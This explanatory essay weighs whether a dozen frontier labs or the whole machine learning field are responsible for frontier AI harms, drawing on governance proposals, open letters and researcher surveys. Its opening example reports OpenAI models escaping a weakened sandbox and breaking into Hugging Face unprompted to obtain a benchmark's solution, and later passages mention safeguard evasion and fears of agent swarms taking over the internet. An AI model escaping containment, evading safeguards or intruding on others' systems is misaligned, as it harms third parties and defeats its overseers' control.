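# Who Is Responsible for Frontier AI: All of Machine Learning or a Few Labs?

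## What the question asks

A small number of organizations build the most capable AI systems, using research published by tens of thousands of people. When one of these systems does harm, or looks likely to, people disagree about who is responsible. Some hold the companies that built it responsible. Others hold the whole field of machine learning responsible, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Still others divide responsibility unequally among everyone who contributed. The disagreement is partly about moral philosophy and partly about the facts of how AI is made.

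A harm reported in July 2026 makes the question concrete. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been testing some of its models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the internet. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) recounts that the models reached the internet anyway and used a previously unknown attack to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download. No OpenAI employee told them to do this, and none knew about it for several days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that the models were trying to get the solution to a hacking exercise.

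OpenAI clearly bears some responsibility here. But public comment over the following weeks often concerned a larger group. Millar (2026) reviewed the season's safety headlines, all of which concerned OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but titled the piece *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. In its *Q&A* (2026), UW News asked five of the University of Washington's own AI researchers about the same news, much as a medical school might ask its doctors about a drug scandal. The digital rights group Fight for the Future addressed the demands in its statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), to "AI companies".

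When someone tells "the AI community" to answer for a harm, they may mean either of two groups. One is the frontier labs. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A frontier lab is an organization that trains such models, either a company or a unit within one. There are roughly a dozen of these labs, depending on where one draws the line. The other group is the whole field, meaning everyone who does and publishes machine learning research in universities, companies and elsewhere.

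Machine learning is a large field and has grown fast. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of its main yearly meetings, received 24,661 submissions for July 2026 and accepted 6,552. According to ICML (2026), 20,456 people attended in person, up from 2,429 in 2017, and general registration sold out for the first time. Submissions to NeurIPS, the field's other giant conference, more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, covers AI more broadly and puts publications of every kind at about 258,000 in 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. None of these figures is a count of researchers, since papers have several authors and productive authors have several papers, but tens of thousands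 is a safe lower bound for the number of people in the field.

Comparing a dozen labs with tens of thousands of researchers is slightly unfair, because it counts organizations on one side and individuals on the other. The groups also overlap, since someone who works at a frontier lab and publishes is a member of the field too.

### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the strongest foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined that term for models that learn from broad data and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. The basic procedure still has the same outline.

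A lab first needs a design for a neural network, which is a program containing a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a procedure for adjusting them. Much of this is in the open literature. The Transformer, for example, is a network design published in a 2017 paper. Bommasani and colleagues list it as one of the three ingredients of scale, along with better hardware and more data. A shared technique is one that any developer can use because it has been published, as the Transformer was, or has spread in some other way. A proprietary technique is one that a single developer uses and keeps secret. Every frontier lab uses both kinds, and outsiders can only guess at the proportions.

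Next, the lab collects and filters text, images and computer code to use as training data. By the early 2020s, leading models were trained on tens of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), according to Stanford HAI. People outside the lab wrote nearly all of that text, mostly with no thought of AI. Outside researchers also develop ways to clean it.

The long and expensive stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a prediction of the next piece, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the correct piece becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection, for a hundred days or more in the largest runs. The number of arithmetic operations that the training takes is the training compute, which researchers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better methods or data can let a model reach the same capability with less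 training compute, and the name for that improvement is algorithmic progress. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better methods

A lab that uses 10²⁶ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in last year's terms. The formula matters for the dispute over responsibility because the lab pays for the compute itself, while the more efficient methods may come partly from other people's papers.

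After pretraining, the lab trains the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it according to each attempt's score. In this stage the lab does much to shape what the model will refuse, how it handles instructions and how well it writes code. The lab then tests the model and decides whether to keep it for its own use, let customers send requests to a copy running on the company's computers, or publish the trained parameters. The second option was the most common among the notable models of 2025 (45 of 95, by Stanford HAI's count). Publishing the parameters makes the model an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That choice is nearly irreversible because, as Perrigo points out, nobody can trace and destroy every copy of a model after its release for free download.

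Outsiders contribute methods, data, hardware and tests. The lab alone decides whether to start a training run, how much compute to use, which safeguards to add or remove, how tightly to seal the sandbox, and whether to release the model. Bommasani and colleagues distinguished research on a model from its deployment, and held that models affect society directly through deployment, which companies control by private practices. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit that picture very well, because the damage happened during a test and one of the models involved had not yet been deployed, but OpenAI still made the decisions that mattered.

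### Academic or industrial, published or secret

Whether a researcher works for a university or a company is a separate question from whether anyone else can read the work. It is easy to confuse the two by assuming that universities do the open research and companies do the secret research.

Universities write most AI papers. Among the AI publications of 2024 with a known affiliation, Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% to academia and 11.5% to industry, with most of the rest from government bodies and nonprofits. In the United States, the industrial share is about a quarter. Companies therefore publish a lot of open research, and some of it is among the best in the field. One of the Best Papers that NeurIPS (2026) announced in December describes Nemotron-Cascade, a reinforcement learning recipe from the family of models that the chipmaker Nvidia develops. It addresses a practical problem in training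 one model on many kinds of task, which is that a coding answer and an answer to an ordinary instruction can take very different amounts of time to produce and check. Because the paper is public, competitors can read how Nvidia handles this. The Transformer paper also came from a team of mostly Google researchers. Academics do secret work too, for instance when a professor consults for a company under a confidentiality agreement, but this work is hard to count because it leaves few traces.

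The proportions are reversed for finished models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, lists 95 for 2025, of which industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, as Stanford HAI also found, and only four developers made it open source. Epoch AI selects models by hand for citations and historical interest as well as performance, so its list is much wider than the frontier. A developer that withholds its code may still describe its method in a paper, publish the trained parameters, or both. For several of their most resource-intensive systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or the length of training.

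The two distinctions bear on responsibility in different ways. Publication affects control, because researchers who publish a method can no longer choose who uses it. Employment affects who pays for the work, who profits from it and who could have told the researcher to stop. A company's published papers are part of the field's output, so evidence that companies invented most of the techniques inside frontier models would not show that the field contributed little to them. Techniques that were public also did not necessarily come from professors.

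### Responsible in what sense

Fight for the Future asked for regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have done and prevents future harm. This request combines two kinds of responsibility that can fall on different people.

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for something that has happened. A driver who looks at her phone and hits a parked car is responsible for the dent in this sense. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to prevent or repair a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. A landlord who buys an old house with lead pipes has a duty to replace them before a family moves in, even though he didn't install them. Somebody could consistently hold that OpenAI alone is answerable for the break-in at Hugging Face and that every machine learning researcher now has some duty to make another one less likely.

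Both kinds of responsibility differ from causal contribution, which only means having played a part in how something came about. Suppose a man invites a friend to dinner, and a car hits the friend on the way. The host contributed causally to the accident, since the friend would otherwise have been safe at home, but nobody would blame him. On most accounts since Aristotle, a person is morally responsible in the backward-looking sense only if they also had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

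People contributed to the July incident in very different ways. Those whose writing ended up in the training data contributed, but it would be absurd to blame them. The researchers who built the test are a harder case. OpenAI was running *ExploitGym* (2026), a research benchmark published two months earlier that measures whether AI agents can turn security flaws into working attacks. Without it, the models would not have been looking for its solution. The researchers also knew that their subject was dangerous. The two best agents they tested had solved 157 and 120 of the exercises within a two-hour limit, and the paper closes with a call for responsible development and stronger defences. Their work was causally close to the harm, but they had no say in which models OpenAI would test, with what safeguards, or behind what barrier.

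The last distinction is between group agents and unorganized collectives. A group agent is a group with a procedure for forming decisions and acting on them as one. A football club is a group agent because its board's vote counts as the club's decision, and the club can sign a player or pay a fine. An unorganized collective is a set of people with something in common but no procedure for deciding together, such as everyone who plays football. OpenAI is a group agent. The field appears to be an unorganized collective, although it contains many group agents, including universities, companies and the committees that run conferences. The frontier labs are harder to classify, because each can make decisions but it is much less clear that the dozen can do so together. Philosophers disagree about whether a collective without a decision procedure can bear responsibility at all.

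### Three answers, and what hangs on them

One view is that a few frontier labs are responsible for what frontier models do, because they alone decide to build, test and release them. Another is that the whole field is responsible, because frontier models consist largely of what the field discovered and gave away. A third is that everyone who contributed is responsible, but unequally, in proportion to things like how much they contributed, how much they could foresee and how much power they had to prevent harm.

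The answer affects who should show restraint. Millar reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. If "we" means the people who run frontier labs, they have a duty to delay or shrink their training runs. If it means the whole field, a doctoral student who has found a cheaper way to train large models has to consider whether to post it.

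The answer also affects whom rules should bind. Perrigo reports that Amodei wants governments to test every model above a certain level of capability before release. Such a rule would apply only to those who build these models. A government that held the whole field responsible would have reason to look at research grants, conference policies and the publication of methods. Rules in those areas would affect far more people and, if badly designed, would do far more harm to science.

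The answer also affects what an individual researcher can say in her own defence. If 100,000 people share responsibility equally, each can reply that her share is only a hundred-thousandth and that the outcome would have been the same without her. Each would then be excused simply because the field is large, which is hard to accept. The few-labs view may be too narrow, since it could excuse a researcher whose published method made a dangerous capability practical, merely because she did not run the final training herself.

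Five points of dispute separate the three views:

- **How concentrated frontier development is.** A dozen labs can carry the responsibility alone only if others cannot soon build the same thing, and by the common estimate that Perrigo cites, open-weight models trail the closed frontier by three to six months.
- **Who invented the techniques inside frontier models.** The whole-field view needs a good part of them to have come from outside the labs, or at least from work that the labs published.
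- **How much shared techniques matter beside computing power and trade secrets.** A published method could be present in every frontier model and still account for little of what separates those models from weaker ones.
- **Whether supplying a technique makes a researcher answerable for its use.** Here the facts about origins run out, and the gap between causal contribution and moral responsibility has to be argued over directly.
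- **Which groups can act together.** A duty to hold back is of little use to a group that has no means of deciding to.

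## The view that a few frontier labs are responsible

Someone who holds the frontier labs responsible need not deny that thousands of other people contributed to their models. The claim is that contribution is the wrong thing to measure, and that responsibility depends on who controlled the outcome, who knew of the danger and who could have stopped. In full, the argument runs:

1. An agent is responsible for a harm to the extent that it controlled what led to the harm, knew or should have known of the danger, and had the power to stop.
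2. The organization that trains a frontier model controls how it builds, tests and releases the model.
3. That organization knows more than anyone else about what the model can do and how it goes wrong.
4. That organization can stop, by halting the training or by keeping the finished model to itself.
5. Nobody outside has control, knowledge and the power to stop to anything like the same degree.
6. So responsibility for frontier models lies mostly with the dozen or so organizations that train them, however many people work in the field.

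A ferry accident illustrates the first premise. The company that sent the boat out in a storm chose to sail, had seen the forecast and could have kept the boat in harbor. The engineer who wrote the standard textbook on hull design did none of this, and nobody would hold her responsible for the drowned passengers, even if the boat's designers had learned everything from her book. The same would be true if the book had five hundred authors. Likewise, another ten thousand machine learning researchers would not change the labs' responsibility.

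The labs' control is the easiest part of this view to show. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. The many researchers who developed classifiers over the decades had no say in that decision. Labs can also act on problems that began elsewhere. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 21 risks written mostly at Google's lab DeepMind, distinguished the point where a harm originates from the points where someone can reduce it. For example, a model may leak a stranger's private details because they were in its training data. The survey's remedies are to redact the data, train in a way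 that limits what the model retains about any one person, or restrict access to the model. The developer controls all of these, even if somebody else put the details online.

Frontier labs know things that outsiders cannot work out from published papers. In June, for example, The Irish Times (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that, as of May, its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. That figure bears on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Labs have less of an advantage with dangers that anyone can measure. The ExploitGym results, for instance, were public before OpenAI ran the July test, though only OpenAI knew which models it was about to run on the exercises, and with which safeguards.

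Labs have also used their power to delay training runs, which university departments and conference committees lack. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

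The fifth premise is the weakest, since labs can have a great deal of control without having all of it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it". A government that could block a dangerous model and doesn't surely bears some responsibility. This adds some legislatures and agencies to those responsible, but it still leaves out nearly everyone who publishes in machine learning.

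### How people inside the labs have taken it

People who work at frontier labs have accepted much of this argument, at least in public. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues called it "particularly important that actors in this space lead by example". Amodei went further in a June 2026 ABC News interview carried by Good Morning America, saying that "the onus primarily falls on us."

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier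 of automated AI development". They wanted this option to exist in case the world needed it later. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not calling for a pause.

The list opened with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. By early August, the blogger Simon Willison quoted a total of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI wrote that pacing might be needed "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

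The statement supports the few-labs view only in part. It was open to employees of frontier companies and not to the whole field, which makes sense if those employees have a special standing. But the signatories addressed their request to a government, arguing that no company could easily slow down by itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Signing also committed nobody to slowing anything. The signatories were in very different positions. Amodei could order a delay at his own company, while an engineer on his staff could only argue for one, refuse to work on the model, or leave.

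In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was more specific about who should act. When he wrote that "we must slow the pace", he mainly meant the frontier companies. He gave two reasons for wanting more caution than before. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, there was the July incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He still thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their misbehavior. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to act as their developers and users intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

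He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. For China, LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes combining pressure, through export controls on chips, with a deal to ban certain uses, test models before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

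Amodei also asked every frontier company to act as if the July incident had happened to it, pointing out that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. His request concerns forward-looking responsibility. When a plane crashes because of a faulty part, other airlines that fly the same model have to inspect their own planes, though nobody blames them for the crash. Frontier companies are in a similar position because they train and test the same kind of agents, while a professor who has no such agents has nothing to inspect.

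The November essay used these ideas to outline a US law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarizes its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed private testers could block a model's release, or even its training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. It also could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

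Amodei also wrote that AI companies should be liable for the harms they cause if they did not take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Complying with the new law would be no defense. Under this standard, a lab that took reasonable care and still did harm would owe nothing, and other people could share responsibility if they were also at fault.

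### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, and he thought Amodei's concern was probably genuine, though not strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. But he objected that a company that presents itself as the responsible party also puts itself forward to set the pace and shape the rules, and he thinks it is a mistake to let the industry do either.

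Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks obey supervisors because a government backs the supervisors and can impose ruinous fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. They would hardly be independent if Anthropic's own backers paid them, he argued, and if they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they would eventually apply for a job there. His prediction is plausible, and it can be tested against Anthropic's experience, since the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in November.

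In reply, a defender of the few-labs view can distinguish having a duty from having the authority to define and enforce it. A restaurant owner is responsible for keeping her kitchen clean, but that doesn't mean she should write the hygiene code or inspect her own kitchen. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that AI companies would slow themselves down if they were liable when their products hacked websites and governments strictly enforced the rules. So he too places responsibility on the labs, but he wants someone else to hold them to it.

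Amodei's November proposals moved some way towards Karpf's position, since outside testers could block a model and ordinary liability law would still apply. But Anthropic is still helping to write the rules that would bind it. Before either essay appeared, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* complained that compliance rules on Anthropic's scale would be too much for a ten-person start-up. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier answers most of that complaint, though not for a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier.

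Anthropic's conduct gives Karpf some support. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to work on the next one. The version Anthropic is trying out lasts 14 days, less than a quarter as long. Amodei also describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

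### The pressure of competition

Another objection is that the labs have less power to stop than the argument assumes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI leaders that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, the choice that is best for each side individually leaves both worse off. Suppose two evenly matched labs would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. If one slows, the other can take the lead by racing, and if one races, the other has to race to keep up. Each therefore races whatever it expects its rival to do.

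Leo Gao of OpenAI made the same point in a comment on the July statement: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

How far this objection excuses a lab depends on what the lab would have to stop. A lab can prevent harm by its own model without its rivals' cooperation. OpenAI, for example, did not need a rival's consent to seal its sandbox properly in July. The objection is stronger when applied to the general pace of AI progress, because a lab that drops out may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. The fourth premise is therefore true of each particular model but only partly true of the frontier as a whole.

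Even so, the labs are freer to slow down than they sometimes suggest. Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors approve of a delay, and their approval would not stop a rival from catching up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he judged that Anthropic could bear the setback, so it is a poor excuse for not stopping.

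The labs also create some of the competitive pressure they complain about. Amodei calls his strategy for Anthropic a race to the top: a leading company adopts good safety practices, and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that its own practices are still far from good enough. If he is right, a lab that blames competition should also acknowledge its part in creating it.

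Competitive pressure does little to shift responsibility onto machine learning as a whole. A trucking firm that makes its drivers speed because its rivals do may deserve less blame than one that does so without that pressure. The rest of the blame might go to the rivals, or to a government that never enforces the speed limit, but it would be strange to blame the people who improved the diesel engine.

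### What a university researcher owes

If the argument is sound, a machine learning researcher at a university has no special duty concerning frontier models. On this view, the doctoral student who has found a cheaper way to train large models may post her paper. She knows that her method will save money, but not what any lab is about to train with it. She can't decide which safeguards a lab will use or whether it will release the result. She has some power, because she could keep the paper to herself, but that would withhold only one method and wouldn't stop a training run.

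She still has the duties of a citizen. She can vote for people who take the risks seriously, support rules for the labs and speak up when a company misleads the public. Her training may also make her more likely than most people to notice problems. If that gives her a duty to warn people, an economist or a security expert who could notice the same problems would have it too, even without having contributed anything to machine learning.

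The exemption from responsibility depends on what a person does, not on who employs her. A professor who advises a frontier lab part-time on its safeguards has some control and inside knowledge, and she is responsible for her advice. If an outside evaluator had the power to block a training run, as Amodei proposes, the evaluator would be responsible for letting one go ahead.

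## The view that the whole field is responsible

A defender of field-wide responsibility would say that this understates the university researcher's responsibility. Suppose the engineer who wrote the textbook on hull design had also trained the ferry's officers, helped judge a yearly prize for the fastest boat, and owned shares in the ferry company. It would be odd for her to say that the accident had nothing to do with her, even though she didn't send the boat out in the storm.

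Machine learning researchers, as a group, supply the frontier labs with methods, train their staff, decide what counts as good work, and gain from the results. Each of these connections gives a separate argument that the field is responsible, and the arguments don't all apply to the same people. A hard case for these arguments is a professor who writes software that finds tumors in medical scans and whose papers no frontier lab has ever used.

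### Four arguments

Labs build frontier models from a shared pool of published methods. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, credits universities with "many of the foundational breakthroughs behind modern AI". Their contribution may vary by technique, but no lab invented everything it uses. Researchers who publish a powerful general method know that anyone, including the labs, can use it, so on this view they can't disown what the labs do with it.

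This argument doesn't apply to the professor if it is made one paper at a time, since she gave the labs nothing they used. A defender can reply that the stock is a joint product and that it is partly luck whose work a lab picks up. If two researchers publish equally good ways to speed up training and a lab adopts one of them, it seems arbitrary to hold only that researcher responsible. The reply works for those two researchers but not for the professor, because nobody training a language model would have considered her tumor software. Many researchers' cases are less clear than hers, since labs keep so much secret that an outsider often can't tell whose work they have used.

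Universities also train the people the labs hire. Geoffrey Hinton taught Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI and served as its chief scientist (Fortune, 2024). This argument can apply to the professor even if the labs never use her papers, because a student who has learned to train neural networks on scans can train them on text. But graduates choose their own jobs, and a driving instructor isn't to blame when a former pupil speeds. The argument better supports a duty to current students, such as giving them an honest account of the risks before recommending them to a lab. It doesn't apply to researchers who have no students.

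The field's benchmarks, prizes and review standards reward capability. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) describes the usual pattern of work, in which researchers share a public dataset, a set of tasks and a scoring method, and everyone tries to beat the best published result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that accuracy and benchmark rank dominate evaluation, while negative results and sharp criticism get little credit. Prizes can also favor capability, as when a NeurIPS Best Paper award in 2026 went to Nvidia's recipe for training a more capable model.

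These standards also make it hard for researchers to question the field's direction in its own publications. NeurIPS and ICML now have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result, but most of these papers propose repairs and few propose new priorities. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) suggests that this is because a reviewer can test by experiment whether a benchmark is faulty, while the claim that the field should work on something else calls for a judgment about the long run, which is harder to defend in a written review. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that rewards for publication can spread weaker research practices without deliberate misconduct, and extends the worry to the questions and methods that a community continues to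 support.

This argument applies to the professor if she reviews for the big conferences, asks authors for higher scores or ranks job candidates by their benchmark results, all of which she could do differently. The argument is weaker on how much difference that would make to frontier models. Labs have commercial reasons to want capable models whatever reviewers think, and none of these papers measures how much the field's habits have sped the labs up. Still, this is probably the best of the four arguments for holding the whole field responsible, because reviewing and ranking are ordinary parts of a researcher's job and the argument applies whether or not a lab has read her papers.

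Finally, members of the field gain money and standing from AI's success. Kou and colleagues argue that researchers win funding and authority by promising social benefits, and can support those promises by citing the ones made in earlier papers, even if the earlier benefits never arrived. This argument rests on the idea that a person who profits from a wrong may owe something towards repairing it, even without being at fault. For example, someone who inherits a stolen painting should return it even though he did not steal it.

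This argument applies most easily to the professor, because it doesn't require her to have contributed anything. If enthusiasm about chatbots helped her win a grant, she has benefited. But the argument supports only a forward-looking duty, and it also applies to many people outside the field, including Nvidia's shareholders and the electricians who wire data centers. The labs' success has also hurt some researchers. A university group that can no longer afford to study the strongest models may have less standing than it had ten years ago.

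### Bengio's letter

On October 8, 2026, the AI newsletter Transformer published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter by Yoshua Bengio (2026). Bengio is a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. He addressed the letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", a group that includes a large part of the field.

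He began with himself, writing that his work in deep learning "helped lead us to this point", one that he thinks threatens whole societies. For a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were all building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. He calls this motivated reasoning that let him keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened much earlier.

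Bengio, however, asked people who work at frontier labs to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort. If safety is truly their priority, he wrote, "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". He said he was not passing judgment on those who stay, and he granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also said the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough about it.

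The letter gives some support to the view that the whole field is responsible for what has already happened. Bengio was a university researcher who ran no frontier lab, and he still thinks he bears some responsibility. But he blames himself mainly for dismissing warnings, and says much less about having published. That fits the ordinary condition that people are responsible only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The same blame would extend to other researchers who dismissed the warnings because it was more comfortable to do so, but not obviously to the professor with her tumor software or a student who entered the field last year. Bengio is also one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, so most researchers have had less influence than he has.

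He is much closer to the few-labs view on what should happen now. He didn't ask professors to publish less or to stop sending their students to the labs. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that within a week, he and Hinton had joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches. He appealed to lab employees and then to governments, rather than to the field as a whole.

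The letter departs from the few-labs view in one way, by putting the choice to individual employees instead of waiting for their companies. It also relies on the link between teacher and student. A lab can copy a published method without its inventor's approval, but it can't keep a researcher who decides to leave. Bengio has an interest in that decision because he wants to recruit people for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest is a reason to read his advice on where to go next with some care, but it hardly explains why he would confess to motivated reasoning.

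### Answering to nobody

Bengio gave an account of himself voluntarily, and nobody could have made him do it. Kou and colleagues think that accountability in machine learning research is normally voluntary in this way. They take their idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A surgeon has this relationship with a medical board. In machine learning, the actor would be the research community and the forum would be the people its work affects, but they have no established relationship. The affected people have to learn the technical language, find out what went wrong and propose remedies, while the researchers can carry on without hearing from them.

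They are particularly concerned about the gap between the promises made in papers and what the methods do. They cite a 2014 paper on face recognition that described its results as "closely approaching human-level performance". They contrast such claims with the case of Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error.

Kou and colleagues also reply to three excuses for not defending claims about social benefit. The first is that social effects are not a machine learning researcher's job. They answer that researchers don't have to become social scientists to justify their own claims. The second is that authors could delete the claims, but Kou and colleagues think readers and funders would go on assuming the benefits. The third is that nobody can trace the path from a general claim to a particular harm. They accept that the path is unclear but deny that this justifies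 doing nothing. They want authors to support claims about social benefit with evidence, as authors already do for claims about performance. Specialists in human-computer interaction would help catalog the common kinds of claim and the evidence that suits each.

This argument is about systems that fail to do what was promised, while the worry about frontier models is mostly about systems that work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, but exaggerated claims about their abilities were not the cause. Kou and colleagues are impatient with critics who concentrate on models that "work too well", and they leave the causal links between claims and harms to future work. They also don't need the community to be a group agent, since authors and reviewers could apply their remedy one paper at a time.

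The argument applies even to researchers whose work nobody has used, because it makes them answerable for what they say. If the professor writes that her software will save lives, she owes her readers some evidence. The argument could also be extended to frontier AI. A paper on cheaper training might promise to make AI available to everyone without mentioning that the same method makes the largest models cheaper too. Its author would then owe readers an explanation for the omission, but she would be responsible for much less than if she had to answer for what a lab trains with the paper's help.

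Some researchers seem willing to answer to a forum of this kind. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 people who had published at the top conferences, and a strong majority thought that machine learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication.

### What researchers themselves think

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey that asked about responsibility directly. The team collected 43,325 AI-related papers from an online archive, with 165,226 authors in total, and emailed 99,516 of those authors, chosen at random. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024. About 7.6 percent of those invited started it, and the final dataset has 4,260 responses, roughly 4 percent of those invited. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations.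 They came from 92 countries, most often the United States (25 percent), the United Kingdom (11 percent) and China (8 percent).

The questionnaire asked respondents to choose from lists of possible benefits and harms, agree or disagree with statements, and answer an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Two thirds agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who interpreted it as a desire to take responsibility.

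That reading may be too generous, because it is unclear from the statement who creates an AI system. A professor who agreed with it may have meant that people like her should answer for AI's effects, or she may have been thinking of OpenAI. The result is compatible with either view, and perhaps fits the few-labs view slightly better, since a majority also thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

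The answers to the open question count against field-wide responsibility. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system's makers have released it. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that respondents believe in a "division of moral labour", with researchers answering for the science itself and everyone else answering for what people do with it. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that the public and the researchers disagree about who is responsible for keeping the use of AI safe.

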